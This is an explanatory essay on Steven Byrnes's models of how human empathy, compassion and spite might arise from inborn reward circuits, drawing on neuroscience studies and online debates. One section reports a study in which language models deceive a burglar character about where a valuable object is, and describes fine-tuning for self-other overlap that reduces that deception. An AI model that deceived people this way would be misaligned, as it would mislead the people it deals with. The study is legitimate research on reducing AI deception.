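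Jan Kulveit, commenting on the essay, suggested another way empathy could arise without a dedicated reward. He argued that the easiest way to predict a person is to simulate him with one's own brain, and that the simulation stirs up similar feelings. Byrnes replied that people can draw an analogy without adopting every feeling attached to it. Someone who enjoys sliding a fork into tofu can reasonably expect to enjoy doing the same with feta, but someone who picks up tofu only for its taste has no reason to expect that feta will please her. Similarly, a person with no social drives might think of being punched when he sees someone else punched, but he dislikes being punched because it hurts, and seeing it happen to someone else doesn't hurt him. Another commenter added that he feels gleeful when he imagines an opponent's dismay at a sudden comeback, so simulating a feeling doesn't always mean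 sharing it.

### When the spillover could last

The calculation assumes that the person sees others in pain many times, that her brain learns at the same steady rate from good and bad surprises, that it can tell her own pain from someone else's, and that another person's pain brings her no reward or punishment. Each of these assumptions could be wrong.

Much of the spillover remains after only a few experiences. V is still −2.95 after five, and many people in peaceful places have rarely watched anyone take a hard punch. A person who already finds suffering unpleasant may also look away, which gives her brain fewer chances to correct the value. Slow learning also preserves the spillover. If α were 0.01 instead of 0.1, V would still be −4.09 after twenty experiences.

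The brain may also learn more slowly from false alarms than from real harm. In the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes considers how people tense their stomachs when they see someone else punched. Protecting oneself once is worth tensing needlessly fifty times, so he expects the brain to correct this reflex only weakly. He doesn't extend the argument to motives. He estimates that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe, so he expects it to distinguish similar cases much better when it judges value. One of Millidge's readers similarly argued that a stray flinch might survive because it does little harm, but that learning should discourage a rat from giving up food to spare another rat, because the rat loses something valuable.

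Shared concepts also slow the correction. In the three-signal model, the correction is split equally between "pain" and "someone else". Once the child has learned that another's pain brings her neither reward nor punishment, these signals have weights of −2.5 and +2.5, which cancel. Her own pain now has a value of only −7.5, because it uses the same "pain" signal. When she next hurts herself often enough to relearn the full −10, the value of another's pain becomes −1.25. After another round of both lessons, it is −0.31. Each time the spillover returns, it is a quarter of its previous size. It would last only if nothing in her brain marked whose pain it was. In that case, if both kinds of pain were equally common, she would value each at around −5 and badly underrate her own.

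Byrnes first raised the problem of unlearning in a comment under Millidge's post. Millidge replied that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience, and become hardened to things they see often. Where empathy survives, he suggested, the brain may pass the error signal to another region, which supplies positive or negative reward depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge thus concedes much of Byrnes's point, because concern still starts from the overlap between self and other but now needs an additional source of reward to last. Byrnes asked how that region would tell friends from enemies, which he regards as a major question in his own research.

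### Simple rewards and culture

The assumption that another's pain has no effect on one's own rewards is false for small children, since a parent who is ill or upset may be slower to make dinner. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that in a very social species, other people's welfare predicts one's own so often that the brain might learn to value it without any extra circuit. The −2 in the table would then come from ordinary selfish rewards.

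Byrnes doubts that kindness learned only because it is useful would last into adulthood. Driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, yet he started without hesitation once he was old enough. By the same logic, someone who is kind only because it benefits them will turn on you once it no longer does. The commenter answered that kindness benefits people in nearly every setting, so they rarely have occasion to unlearn it. This could explain a lot of everyday courtesy, but not why people make sacrifices to help someone who can never return the help.

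Alex Turner doubts that the genome can locate learned concepts such as other people's thoughts. He and the AI researcher Quintin Pope developed a broader alternative called shard theory, in which a person's values consist of many learned influences on her decisions, or shards, each active in particular circumstances. Crude inborn rewards build shards by strengthening whatever thoughts came just before the reward. A toddler who likes the taste of juice starts to reach for the bottle, later makes plans to get juice, and eventually values it. Concern for people could grow similarly from simple rewards such as warmth, food and company, with culture providing examples and rules, so the genome would not need a separate reward for a friend's good fortune.

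Byrnes agrees that inborn rewards may be simple, and guesses that dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode could describe them all. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, from which it learned very complicated preferences about positions on the board. Simple rewards can therefore produce complex values, as shard theory requires, but Byrnes thinks it still matters whether one of those rewards responds to other people's feelings.

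Shard theory also has to explain why concern for others doesn't fade. Perhaps people protect the values they already have. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He thus avoids an experience that would change what he wants. Someone who values kindness could likewise refuse to find out whether cruelty is enjoyable. This may preserve some values, but people can't avoid seeing others' distress, and the value estimate could change each time they see it.

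Matthew Barnett proposed a different explanation in the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*. In a prosperous society at peace, hurting people is usually bad for the person who does it. He thinks people learn this and adopt it as a moral principle, not just as practical advice, so they don't abandon it as soon as circumstances change. Given enough time, a different environment would produce different principles. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, for example, most people would probably come to think it wrong. Barnett thinks people's concern for others is sincere. In his view, they care a great deal about family, friends and their own group, but rather little about strangers when helping them requires sacrifice.

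Byrnes replied that using a bookmark and wearing shoes that fit are nearly always sensible, but nobody treats them as moral rules. People abandon these habits without guilt when they have a reason to, such as a book too fragile for a bookmark. He thinks moral rules differ because they concern what other people will think of us, and humans have an inborn drive to earn the approval of those they admire. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral principles. He suggested that these are the ones people learn in moral terms, perhaps because sincere conviction makes a person easier to trust. His suggestion may well explain which rules adults teach, but not why children sincerely accept them.

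A more radical objection is that children absorb values from their culture without any reward. One reader suggested to Byrnes that babies seem to learn that hidden objects still exist just by living among adults who take it for granted, and that perhaps they pick up kindness the same way. The reader drew on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people inherit many of their mental tools through culture.

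Byrnes answered that newborn chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist even when they have had no contact with other animals, so the analogy's starting example is doubtful. He added that even in kind cultures, people can conceive of being mean, and they choose between kindness and meanness according to what they want. In his account, children also imitate others because they want to. A child may copy someone who shows her where the apples are, or take up skateboarding because children she admires do it.

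In Byrnes's model, only reward changes desires. If that is right, a child can learn from her culture what kindness is, but she won't come to want to be kind unless some reward supports it. This is an assumption of the model, however, so it can't settle whether the model is right. The variety of moral codes doesn't settle it either, since Byrnes also expects norms to differ between cultures.

### Simulated agents with a hungry partner

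Simulations can test part of the argument, because their designers know which rewards the agents receive. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes a simulation of two agents, based on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

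The Possessor's reward depends on its drive D, a measure of how far its body is from a good state:

r = β(D before − D after)

Here β is a scaling constant. D is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a hungry Possessor earns about 2.94β by eating. In some versions, the researchers coupled the two bodies by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D of Possessor + 0.5 × D of Partner

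Relieving the Partner's hunger then earns about 1.47β.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, with twenty training runs for each. The first observed only its own energy and had no coupling to the Partner's. The second could also observe the Partner's energy, the third had the coupling but could not observe the Partner, and the fourth had both. The Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short even when they could observe that the Partner was starving. Those with coupling learned to keep both agents alive. The ones that could not observe the Partner passed food often and indiscriminately, while the ones that could passed it mainly when the Partner needed it. Coupling was also necessary in a five-position corridor and in an open field where both agents could move and one could rescue the other.

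This result is consistent with Byrnes's claim that knowing about another's need doesn't by itself create a motive to help. But Yoshida and Man had already worked out that a Possessor whose reward doesn't depend on the Partner does best by always eating, so the result followed largely from the rewards they chose. The experiment is also a weak test of Millidge's idea, because the agents received their own energy and the Partner's as separate inputs and had little reason to confuse the two. A better test would be to give the network a single concept of hunger that covers both itself and the Partner, then check whether food sharing appears early in training and later fades.

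A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), removed the direct access to the Partner's state. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Both agents used the same network, as if they were members of one species who made the same faces. The Possessor trained a decoder to infer its energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression.

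In the corridor, Possessors with the trained decoder kept both agents alive for an average of about 350 steps without coupling, and for averages of 2,147 to 2,812 steps with it. Coupled Possessors with an untrained decoder also did better than expected, at 1,125 to 1,628 steps, though these results varied widely. Yoshida and Man suspect this has to do with representing energy as a continuous quantity, and say it needs further study.

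In the simulations, the decoder generalises from the Possessor to the Partner before reward is calculated. It learns only from the Possessor's own body, so the Partner's hunger never trains it to stop responding, and its estimate of that hunger directly affects the Possessor's reward. A brain could in principle do something similar. But the researchers built in both the matching expressions and the coupling, so the simulations can't show whether evolution gave humans either one.

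### Overlap between self and other in language models

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create self-other overlap directly. They define it as the extent to which a model has similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and others in similar contexts. They took the idea from research on empathy. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. These correlations don't show whether overlap produces concern or whether some inborn reward for others' welfare maintains the overlap.

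The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model intended to steal an object and had to say which room it would recommend to itself. In the other, Bob intended to steal the object and the model had to say which room it would recommend to Bob. Fine-tuning then reduced the average squared difference between the model's internal activity at one layer on the two prompts.

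In the test, the model plays a character who wants to steal an expensive object and shares a house with a burglar called Bob. Bob asks where the object is, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers fine-tuned each of three language models five times and tested every version on 250 examples.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After fine-tuning |
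|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still tell themselves from Bob. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of them always correctly reported where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time. On a general test of ability, the smallest model's score barely changed and the other two lost about half a point out of roughly nine. In a treasure hunt, deception also disappeared in the two larger models but stayed above 99 per cent in Mistral. Carauleanu and colleagues report a similar reduction in deception in a game where one simulated agent can lure another into a trap.

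These changes in behaviour are large, but they are weak evidence of concern for Bob. A thief who recommends a room to himself will presumably choose the one with the valuable object. Training the model to process Bob's question in the same way should push it towards the same answer, which is also the honest one. The treasure hunt shows that the effect isn't tied to the original wording, but it also tests whether the model misleads Bob about something valuable. None of these tests measures whether the model would give anything up for Bob.

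In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes groups Carauleanu's claims about empathy with Millidge's, and his objection about unlearning applies to both. After fine-tuning, the models are like the child whose value for another's pain starts at −5. The language-model tests came right after fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. A stricter test would then train the models on tasks that reward misleading Bob and measure how quickly the deception returned.

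Carauleanu accepted much of this in a discussion with Byrnes. He agreed that the brain probably has special mechanisms that stop it from unlearning the overlap between self and other. He suggested that one of them might make the brain more tolerant of mistakes in its empathic responses, so that it doesn't correct them when the expected reward fails to arrive. He had no model of how this would work.

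## How the brain might register another person's feelings

If an inborn circuit rewards people for a friend's happiness, it needs a signal that the friend is happy. Byrnes thinks this signal comes from the machinery the brain uses to track its own feelings, when that machinery responds for a fraction of a second to someone else instead. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. The short talk *"Little glimpses of empathy" as the foundation for social emotions* uses his earlier name for it.

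### From one's own feelings to someone else's

Interoception is the brain's sense of its own body, including signals such as a racing heart, an ache or a chill. From these signals, the cortex learns concepts for recurring feelings such as stress or pleasure. Like other learned concepts, these have no labels, so Byrnes supposes that a short-term predictor finds them. One such predictor learns which patterns in the cortex accompany physiological arousal, the keyed-up bodily state of stress or excitement. He compares it to a linear probe, a simple readout that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something.

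As with the spider predictor, Byrnes sets the learning rate to zero at certain times, in this case whenever the person isn't paying attention to her own body. Someone reading about a furious character has the concept of anger in mind but may be calm or only mildly angry herself. Suppose her own fury counts as 1, her reaction to the book counts as 0.2, and the concept is equally active both times. If the predictor learned from both equally often, its response to the concept would settle near 0.6. If she read about nine furious characters for every time she was furious herself, it would settle near 0.28. Without the pauses in learning, thinking about other people's feelings would gradually make the predictor useless for detecting them.

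Now suppose a woman called Zoe walks into the room looking tense. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the sequence for the person watching her is as follows:

1. An inborn detector picks up Zoe's face or voice and turns on the conspecific flag. The observer's eyes and thoughts turn to her.
2. The flag briefly reduces the observer's attention to his own bodily signals, so the feeling concepts in his cortex no longer have to match the state of his body.
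3. Those concepts settle on whatever best fits the rest of his thoughts, which are now about Zoe. Her tense face activates the concept of stress.
4. The predictor responds to that concept, as it learned to do when the observer was stressed himself. It learns nothing from this moment.
5. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the predictor's output as Zoe's feeling.

The third step relies on associations that the observer learned earlier. For example, he may have noticed that he smiles when he is pleased. This association also works in reverse, so another person's smile activates the concept of pleasure.

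In April 2026 Byrnes renamed the flag the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex, because he now thinks of it as a fast, brief reaction. He doesn't know how the brain would reduce attention to the body. It might suppress the acetylcholine pathways that normally support attention, or use a separate system, perhaps involving serotonin.

One reader doubted the fourth step, arguing that the thoughts "I'm happy" and "she's happy" may resemble each other, but neither is much like the experience of happiness. Byrnes replied that the thoughts only need to share a concept, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. Feelings are hard to put into words, but people learn to recognise other things that are hard to describe, such as the look of a particular battery compartment. This makes the association plausible, but doesn't show that it is strong enough to drive an inborn reaction.

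The same reader worried that people could cheer themselves up all day by imagining that their friends were happy. Byrnes answered that beliefs constrain thoughts. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable can't simply think that she is happy, although people do sometimes talk themselves into such things. He also doubts that wishing she were happy would have the same effect as believing it. He declined to explain why because he doesn't want to discuss the relevant details of brain algorithms in public, so readers can't check that part of his argument.

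### Why one predictor is not enough

In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss who enjoys exercising arbitrary power. Her employee needs to know that talking to her will probably be stressful for him. To sympathise with her or resent her good mood, he also needs to know how she feels. His stress and her feelings both involve physiological arousal, but they can differ completely.

Byrnes therefore proposes two predictors of the same bodily state. One learns from sights and sounds, and after enough bad meetings it responds whenever Zoe approaches. The other, described above, takes feeling concepts as input and responds if Zoe seems stressed. The table gives made-up response strengths for each, assuming that a tense face activates the concept of stress half as strongly as the employee's own stress does.

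| Situation | Predictor using sights and sounds | Predictor using feeling concepts | Conspecific flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe arrives in high spirits | 0.8 | 0 | on |
| Zoe arrives looking tense | 0.8 | 0.5 | on |
| A gentle colleague arrives looking tense | 0 | 0.5 | on |
| The employee is alone and stressed about a deadline | 0 | 1 | off |

If the brain used only the first predictor, it would register a cheerful Zoe as highly stressed. An employee with any sympathy for her would then want to comfort her whenever she frightened him. The second predictor avoids this mistake, and the flag separates the colleague's stress from the employee's own.

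However, the zero in the first row is questionable. When the employee's attention leaves his body, the active feeling concepts become whichever ones he associates with Zoe, and after years of bad meetings he strongly associates her with stress. "Zoe is stressed" and "Zoe makes me stressed" contain the same concept, and there is no obvious way for the predictor to distinguish which thought activated it. Byrnes says that the predictor's output will not reflect how stressful Zoe is to talk to, but this requires the cortex to separate the two thoughts before they reach the predictor. If the cortex sometimes fails to do this, people should overestimate how tense their more intimidating acquaintances are.

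Byrnes guesses that the first predictor is in the amygdala. The second might be in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, the insula or one of several other places, but he says he really doesn't know. He rewrote this part of the sketch in May 2026 to remove what he called errors and "muddled thinking", but he still thinks the brain has at least two predictors for arousal.

### How this differs from ordinary empathy

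In emotional contagion, the simplest form of empathy, one person's feeling spreads to another, who need not keep track of whose it was first. *The social brain*, a review, gives the example of football fans who seem to act in unison and express the same emotions. A transient empathetic simulation marks the feeling as someone else's, and the observer may feel the opposite. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of a person who notices that a rival is suffering and feels schadenfreude.

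Deliberate perspective-taking is voluntary and slower than the simulation Byrnes describes, which is involuntary and over almost at once. A person who tries to imagine a week in a friend's hospital bed may keep at it for minutes and work out details that no facial expression reveals. Byrnes thinks even the word "simulation" overstates the involuntary process, which only requires that something about Zoe brings stress to mind, not that the observer sees the world from her point of view.

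Inferring beliefs is different again. To judge whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing, an observer has to work out her line of sight, not her feelings. Byrnes thinks the conspecific flag probably makes this harder, because it draws the observer's attention to what he himself can see and hear.

Byrnes rejects the simpler theory that the brain registers feelings mainly through inborn circuits that respond directly to smiles, sobs and tense faces, without simulation. His reason is that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This only counts against a theory based on faces alone, since voices could supply similar cues. A better argument is that, according to *The social brain*, merely knowing that someone is in pain can be enough to evoke a response. A letter can convey this knowledge without any facial or vocal cues.

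### Why only feelings count directly

The Steering Subsystem can use a simulated feeling, but not a simulated view of a saxophone, because it already works with arousal, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes concludes that only what other people seem to feel can directly trigger inborn social reactions, and that what they see or think matters only through some feeling. Suppose Jun tells a friend that Xiu thinks the friend is cute. The friend's inborn circuits can register the pleasure he imagines Xiu feels when she thinks of him, but not her opinion itself.

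A friend who is happy but deceived is a hard case for this rule. Suppose Anna is delighted with her marriage, but Ben knows that her husband is having an affair. Ben probably feels sorry for her, even though she seems happy and his inborn circuits should therefore respond as if all is well.

Byrnes's theory could explain Ben's pity in several ways. Ben may imagine Anna finding out, in which case the predictor responds to the distress he imagines. Even if she never finds out, he can imagine how she would feel if she knew. He may also have come to dislike betrayal itself, because the betrayals he has known about usually ended in misery. His desire for honesty would then apply to Anna's marriage without any simulation.

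These explanations make the rule hard to refute because pity without visible suffering can always be attributed to an imagined feeling or a learned desire. The rule's predictions about timing are easier to test. When Anna smiles at him, Ben should have a brief pleasant reaction before he remembers the affair, and his pity should grow when he pictures her distress. If people reacted just as quickly and strongly to a friend's false belief, without imagining any feeling or drawing on past betrayals, the rule would probably be wrong.

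### Placebos and other people's pain

Most of the relevant experiments concern pain. Brain scans have long shown that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex are active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. But these regions also respond to many other striking events, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the brain treats feeling pain and seeing it in others similarly.

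In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) tested whether reducing people's own pain would also reduce their response to another person's pain. They scanned 102 people, 49 of whom had received a sham painkiller and come to expect relief. Each participant received electric shocks and also watched another person in the scanner room apparently receive them. The experimenters told participants that the other person's pain was unchanged.

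The placebo group rated their own pain lower than the control group did, with an effect size of 0.79 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). They also rated the other person's pain lower (0.52) and found it less unpleasant to watch (0.44). Activity in the insula and cingulate regions together fell by similar amounts for both kinds of pain (0.46 for their own and 0.40 for the other person's).

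In a second experiment, 50 people received a placebo painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. Those who took naltrexone rated both their own pain and the other person's higher, as if the drug had cancelled the placebo's effect.

These results fit Byrnes's idea that a predictor trained on one's own pain also responds to other people's, and Millidge's idea that learned values carry over from self to other. A more ordinary explanation is that participants used their own experience as a guide. Someone who has just found a shock mild may well assume the next person will too, whatever the experimenter says.

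Later results are mixed. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* confirmed that a placebo reduces one's own pain but found no drop in ratings of another person's pain, though it did find a small drop in how unpleasant that pain was to watch. Studies that used pictures of people in pain also differ. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, reported less activity in the posterior insula after a placebo. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, found no reduction specific to the sensory side of pain.

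In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another. They tried to remove the influence of expectations by describing both as agents to improve the brain scan. They predicted that naltrexone would increase both first-hand and empathic pain, but participants who had taken it rated their own shocks as less painful (effect size 0.43) and another person's shocks as less unpleasant to watch (0.36). Their ratings of how much pain the other person felt did not change significantly.

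The study was small, and both original predictions failed. Technical faults also left the researchers without usable brain data. They note that the earlier studies showing that naltrexone cancels the placebo's effect on empathy all came from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated.

In this study and in *ERP Indicators*, the observer's discomfort changed but their judgement of the other person's pain did not. Byrnes would expect one to change without the other, because people can judge someone's pain by deliberate reasoning, while their discomfort depends more on inborn reactions. But many other theories also distinguish feeling from judging. None of these studies measured the simulation itself, only the discomfort that might result from it.

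### Single neurons in rats

Brain scans pool the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so two separate populations in the same place can look like one. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, avoided this problem by recording from electrodes in 17 rats. Each rat watched another receive foot shocks. Later, the observer felt a painful heat laser on its own paws or tail, and heard a tone it had learned to fear.

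The researchers could follow 84 cells through all three sessions. Of these, 59 responded more when the other rat received a shock than when the shock went to an empty grid beside it. Of those 59, 28 also responded to the observer's own pain and 14 to the frightening tone, with only 3 responding to both. A decoder trained to estimate the intensity of the other rat's shocks from the cells' activity could also estimate the intensity of the observer's own pain. When the researchers silenced the region in a different group of rats, the animals froze less while watching another rat receive shocks, but no less when they heard the tone.

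This is the best evidence so far for the kind of overlap Byrnes needs, and it comes from a region where he thinks the second predictor might be. The observers had received shocks themselves some weeks earlier, because rats without that experience show weaker signs of distress when they watch. A predictor trained on the animal's own pain would behave this way.

Ordinary fear learning would also produce these responses. A rat that hears its own squeaks during a shock may learn that squeaks mean danger, and then react to another rat's squeaks without any information about how that rat feels. Carrillo and colleagues also caution that pain and fear may differ in how arousing or noticeable they are, which could explain why different cells responded. Freezing also looks more like emotional contagion than like a signal that the distress belongs to another rat.

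### A readout that did not transfer

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) scanned human brains and reached the opposite conclusion in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. Their 28 participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on an arm or foot. The participants also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies.

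The researchers then applied a readout from earlier studies that predicts how much pain a person feels from activity across the brain. It always distinguished the highest level of heat from the lowest. For the pictures, it picked the worse injury only 32 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A new readout, trained on the pictures, distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest every time, but could not reliably do the same for heat. It relied mostly on regions that people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions. Even within the insula and cingulate regions that were active in both conditions, the two patterns didn't match.

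This experiment comes close to testing Byrnes's fourth step, because it trains a readout on a person's own pain and applies it to someone else's. The readout failed to transfer, but it covered the whole brain, including regions that receive signals from the skin, whereas Byrnes's predictor reads only feeling concepts. Krishnan and colleagues also searched the brain one small area at a time and found none where a readout transferred reliably. But readouts from small areas predicted responses to the pictures poorly even when trained on the pictures, so this search could easily have missed a weak overlap.

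The task may not have produced a transient empathetic simulation. A picture of an injured foot is a poor substitute for a person in the room, and the participants were deliberately imagining the injury as their own. A smaller follow-up with 15 people did not ask them to imagine this, but the original readout still responded much more to the participants' own shocks than to pictures of pain.

More recent work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, published in 2025, says that researchers once agreed that the brain represents felt and observed pain in a shared way, but that this view now faces two serious challenges. The first is that the shared activity may reflect general arousal or negative feeling, and the second is that there may be no shared representation at all. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative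 cues* offers some evidence against the first. It found that different kinds of observed pain evoked a common pattern of brain activity, most consistently in the middle of the insula, and that other unpleasant and arousing images did not evoke it.

### The drop in bodily attention

Byrnes's theory requires at least some neurons to respond to both a person's own feelings and another's, and the rat recordings make this plausible. But other theories predict the same overlap. *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex*, a 2026 review, describes one it calls the interoceptive simulation hypothesis. In this theory, the insula maps another person's distress onto the observer's representations of his own body and passes the result to regions that guide social behaviour. The reuse of concepts that Millidge proposes would also produce overlap.

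Byrnes's account is distinctive in proposing that attention to one's own body briefly drops and that a flag makes the brainstem treat the resulting signal as someone else's. No published experiment seems to have tested either claim. The pain studies compared people's responses to their own pain and to another person's, but none measured whether people became less sensitive to their own bodies at the moment they noticed someone.

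Byrnes counts temperature as part of interoception, so researchers could probably test this by applying barely noticeable pulses of warmth to a person's arm at different moments after a face appears. If he is right, people should miss more of the pulses in the first fraction of a second. A spider appearing suddenly would also draw attention away from the arm, so the results would support him only if people missed more pulses after faces than after other equally startling sights.

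Even a clear drop would not show that the feeling concepts had switched to the other person. Showing that would require a readout trained on the participant's own feelings to respond to the other person's feelings during the same brief interval. Ordinary brain scans track blood flow over several seconds, which is too slow to isolate that interval, so Byrnes could argue that Krishnan and colleagues missed the effect because their scans averaged over it. Faster recordings from electrodes would make that argument much harder to defend.

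## Compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he thinks a single inborn circuit, which he calls the compassion/spite circuit, can make one person sorry and another pleased at the same man's misery. The circuit takes the brief signal that another person seems to feel good or bad and turns it into reward. Whether the reward is positive or negative depends on whether the observer regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how much the encounter stirs up the observer.

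### From another's feeling to one's own reward

Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams. The formula below is only an illustration of his verbal model, and the ranges of its terms are arbitrary:

r = C · A · F · P

- r is the reward the observer receives.
- C is the conspecific flag, which is 1 when another person has caught his attention or come to mind, and 0 otherwise.
- A is his own arousal at that moment, from 0 to 1.
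- F is the friend-enemy parameter, from −1 for someone he wants to attack at once to +1 for someone entirely on his side.
- P is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight.

Suppose the observer notices three people who all seem equally unhappy, so that C is 1 and P is −0.6 each time.

| Unhappy person | A | F | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| Boss | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.43 |
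| Enemy | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.15 |

The friend's unhappiness is unpleasant for the observer, and the boss's is nearly twice as unpleasant because he reacts more strongly to meeting her. The enemy's unhappiness is mildly pleasant. If the enemy cheered up and P rose to +0.6, the observer would receive a reward of −0.15 and resent it. These rewards train his value estimates in the usual way, so he comes to want his friend to be happy and his enemy to be miserable, and plans accordingly.

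Because the terms multiply, the reward is zero if any one of them is zero. When F is 0, for example, a stranger's agony has no effect, however startling it is. Most people mind seeing a stranger get hurt, so the model needs a default F for strangers somewhat above zero.

Arousal here means a jump lasting a fraction of a second, as when someone recognises a face in a crowd, rather than the slow drift that makes a person more alert in the morning than in the afternoon. The arousal is the observer's own, not what he attributes to the other person.

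Byrnes added the factor A because a neighbour and a boss can both count as friends, yet people react more strongly to the boss's moods. He thinks A tracks how much is at stake in an encounter. Some of this may be inborn. For example, he suspects that tall people raise arousal in others because they could win a fight. The rest depends on what people learn about who can change their lives. He thinks the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons whose activity can rise and fall within half a second, controls arousal throughout the brain.

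Byrnes also considers the more general possibility that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse, whether or not they are social. He adds that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, which people call being overwhelmed. The formula omits this, so it would wrongly predict that the more a surprise party startles someone, the more he enjoys it.

Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that people feel better than usual after relieving someone's suffering. He thinks sympathy explains only the relief, and that the extra pleasure comes from a wish for approval. But a friend who has just received help is often glad as well as free of pain. If P rises from −0.6 to +0.3, the reward in the formula goes from −0.24 to +0.12, so sympathy alone could account for some of the extra pleasure.

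### How someone becomes a friend or an enemy

Byrnes says he is unsure how the brain sets the friend-enemy parameter, F. His main suggestion is that it depends partly on whether we like the person. F moves towards friend if thinking about the person tends to coincide with something good, and towards enemy if it tends to coincide with something bad. For example, if a stranger feeds a hungry man, he may come to like her much as he might come to like a warm sweater. Her happiness then becomes rewarding to him. Food can start this process without any social reward, so the explanation isn't circular.

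A rule like the one for updating values shows how this might work:

F ← F + α(v − F)

Here v is how good or bad things are while one is thinking of the person, and α is the learning rate. If F starts at 0, α is 0.1 and v is 0.8 at every meeting, ten meetings raise F to about 0.52. A betrayal with v at −1 then lowers F only to 0.37, so the victim would still regard the traitor as a friend. But one betrayal can end a real friendship, so the brain would have to learn faster when the stakes are high, or use other circuits that change F directly.

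Byrnes expects many such circuits to exist. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory as an explanation, because until someone specifies the circuits, one can choose whatever value of F fits each example.

He also supposes that short-term predictors, the learned circuits that forecast inborn reactions, are attached to the parameter. These would let the brain remember that someone is a friend and extend the same warmth to people who resemble her. Showing sympathy can also make someone seem like a friend, because people learn from experience that those who get upset on their behalf tend to help them and so are good to have around.

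Gratitude could arise in the same way. When Alice helps Bob, he likes her and attends to her more, so her happiness becomes more rewarding to him and he wants to help her in return. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that gratitude feels more like owing a debt. Byrnes replied that Bob may also dislike the thought of Alice regretting helping him, which involves her opinion of him as well as her happiness.

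The formula treats F as one number, but Byrnes expects the brain to use two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one for "friend" and one for "enemy". He bases this on an analogy with hunger, where he says the hypothalamus has separate groups of cells for being hungry and being full, and activity in one suppresses the other. A single group would have to signal enmity by firing below its normal rate, and since that rate can't fall below zero, this could leave little room for degrees of hatred. Byrnes guesses that both groups are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus but says he doesn't know.

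### Four kinds of reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's output by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and by whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire oneself |
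| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Suppose a woman's rival loses a tennis match. If the woman hears about it from a friend, her pleasure is Schadenfreude Reward. If she beats the rival herself and the rival glares at her across the net, her pleasure is Provocation Reward. F and P are both negative in each case, so the formula gives a positive reward. But she learns different things. After the first experience, she may hope for more bad news about her rival, and after the second, she may look for another chance to annoy the rival.

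In Byrnes's account, the four names therefore refer to clusters of situations in which one circuit produces reward, not to four separate drives. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but grants that evolution could just as well have produced two, three or seven circuits. He also thinks that love, lust, play, loneliness and the wish to be feared depend on other circuits. He has developed the two friendly kinds of reward much further than the two hostile ones because he thinks they matter more for AI.

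### Fair and unfair players

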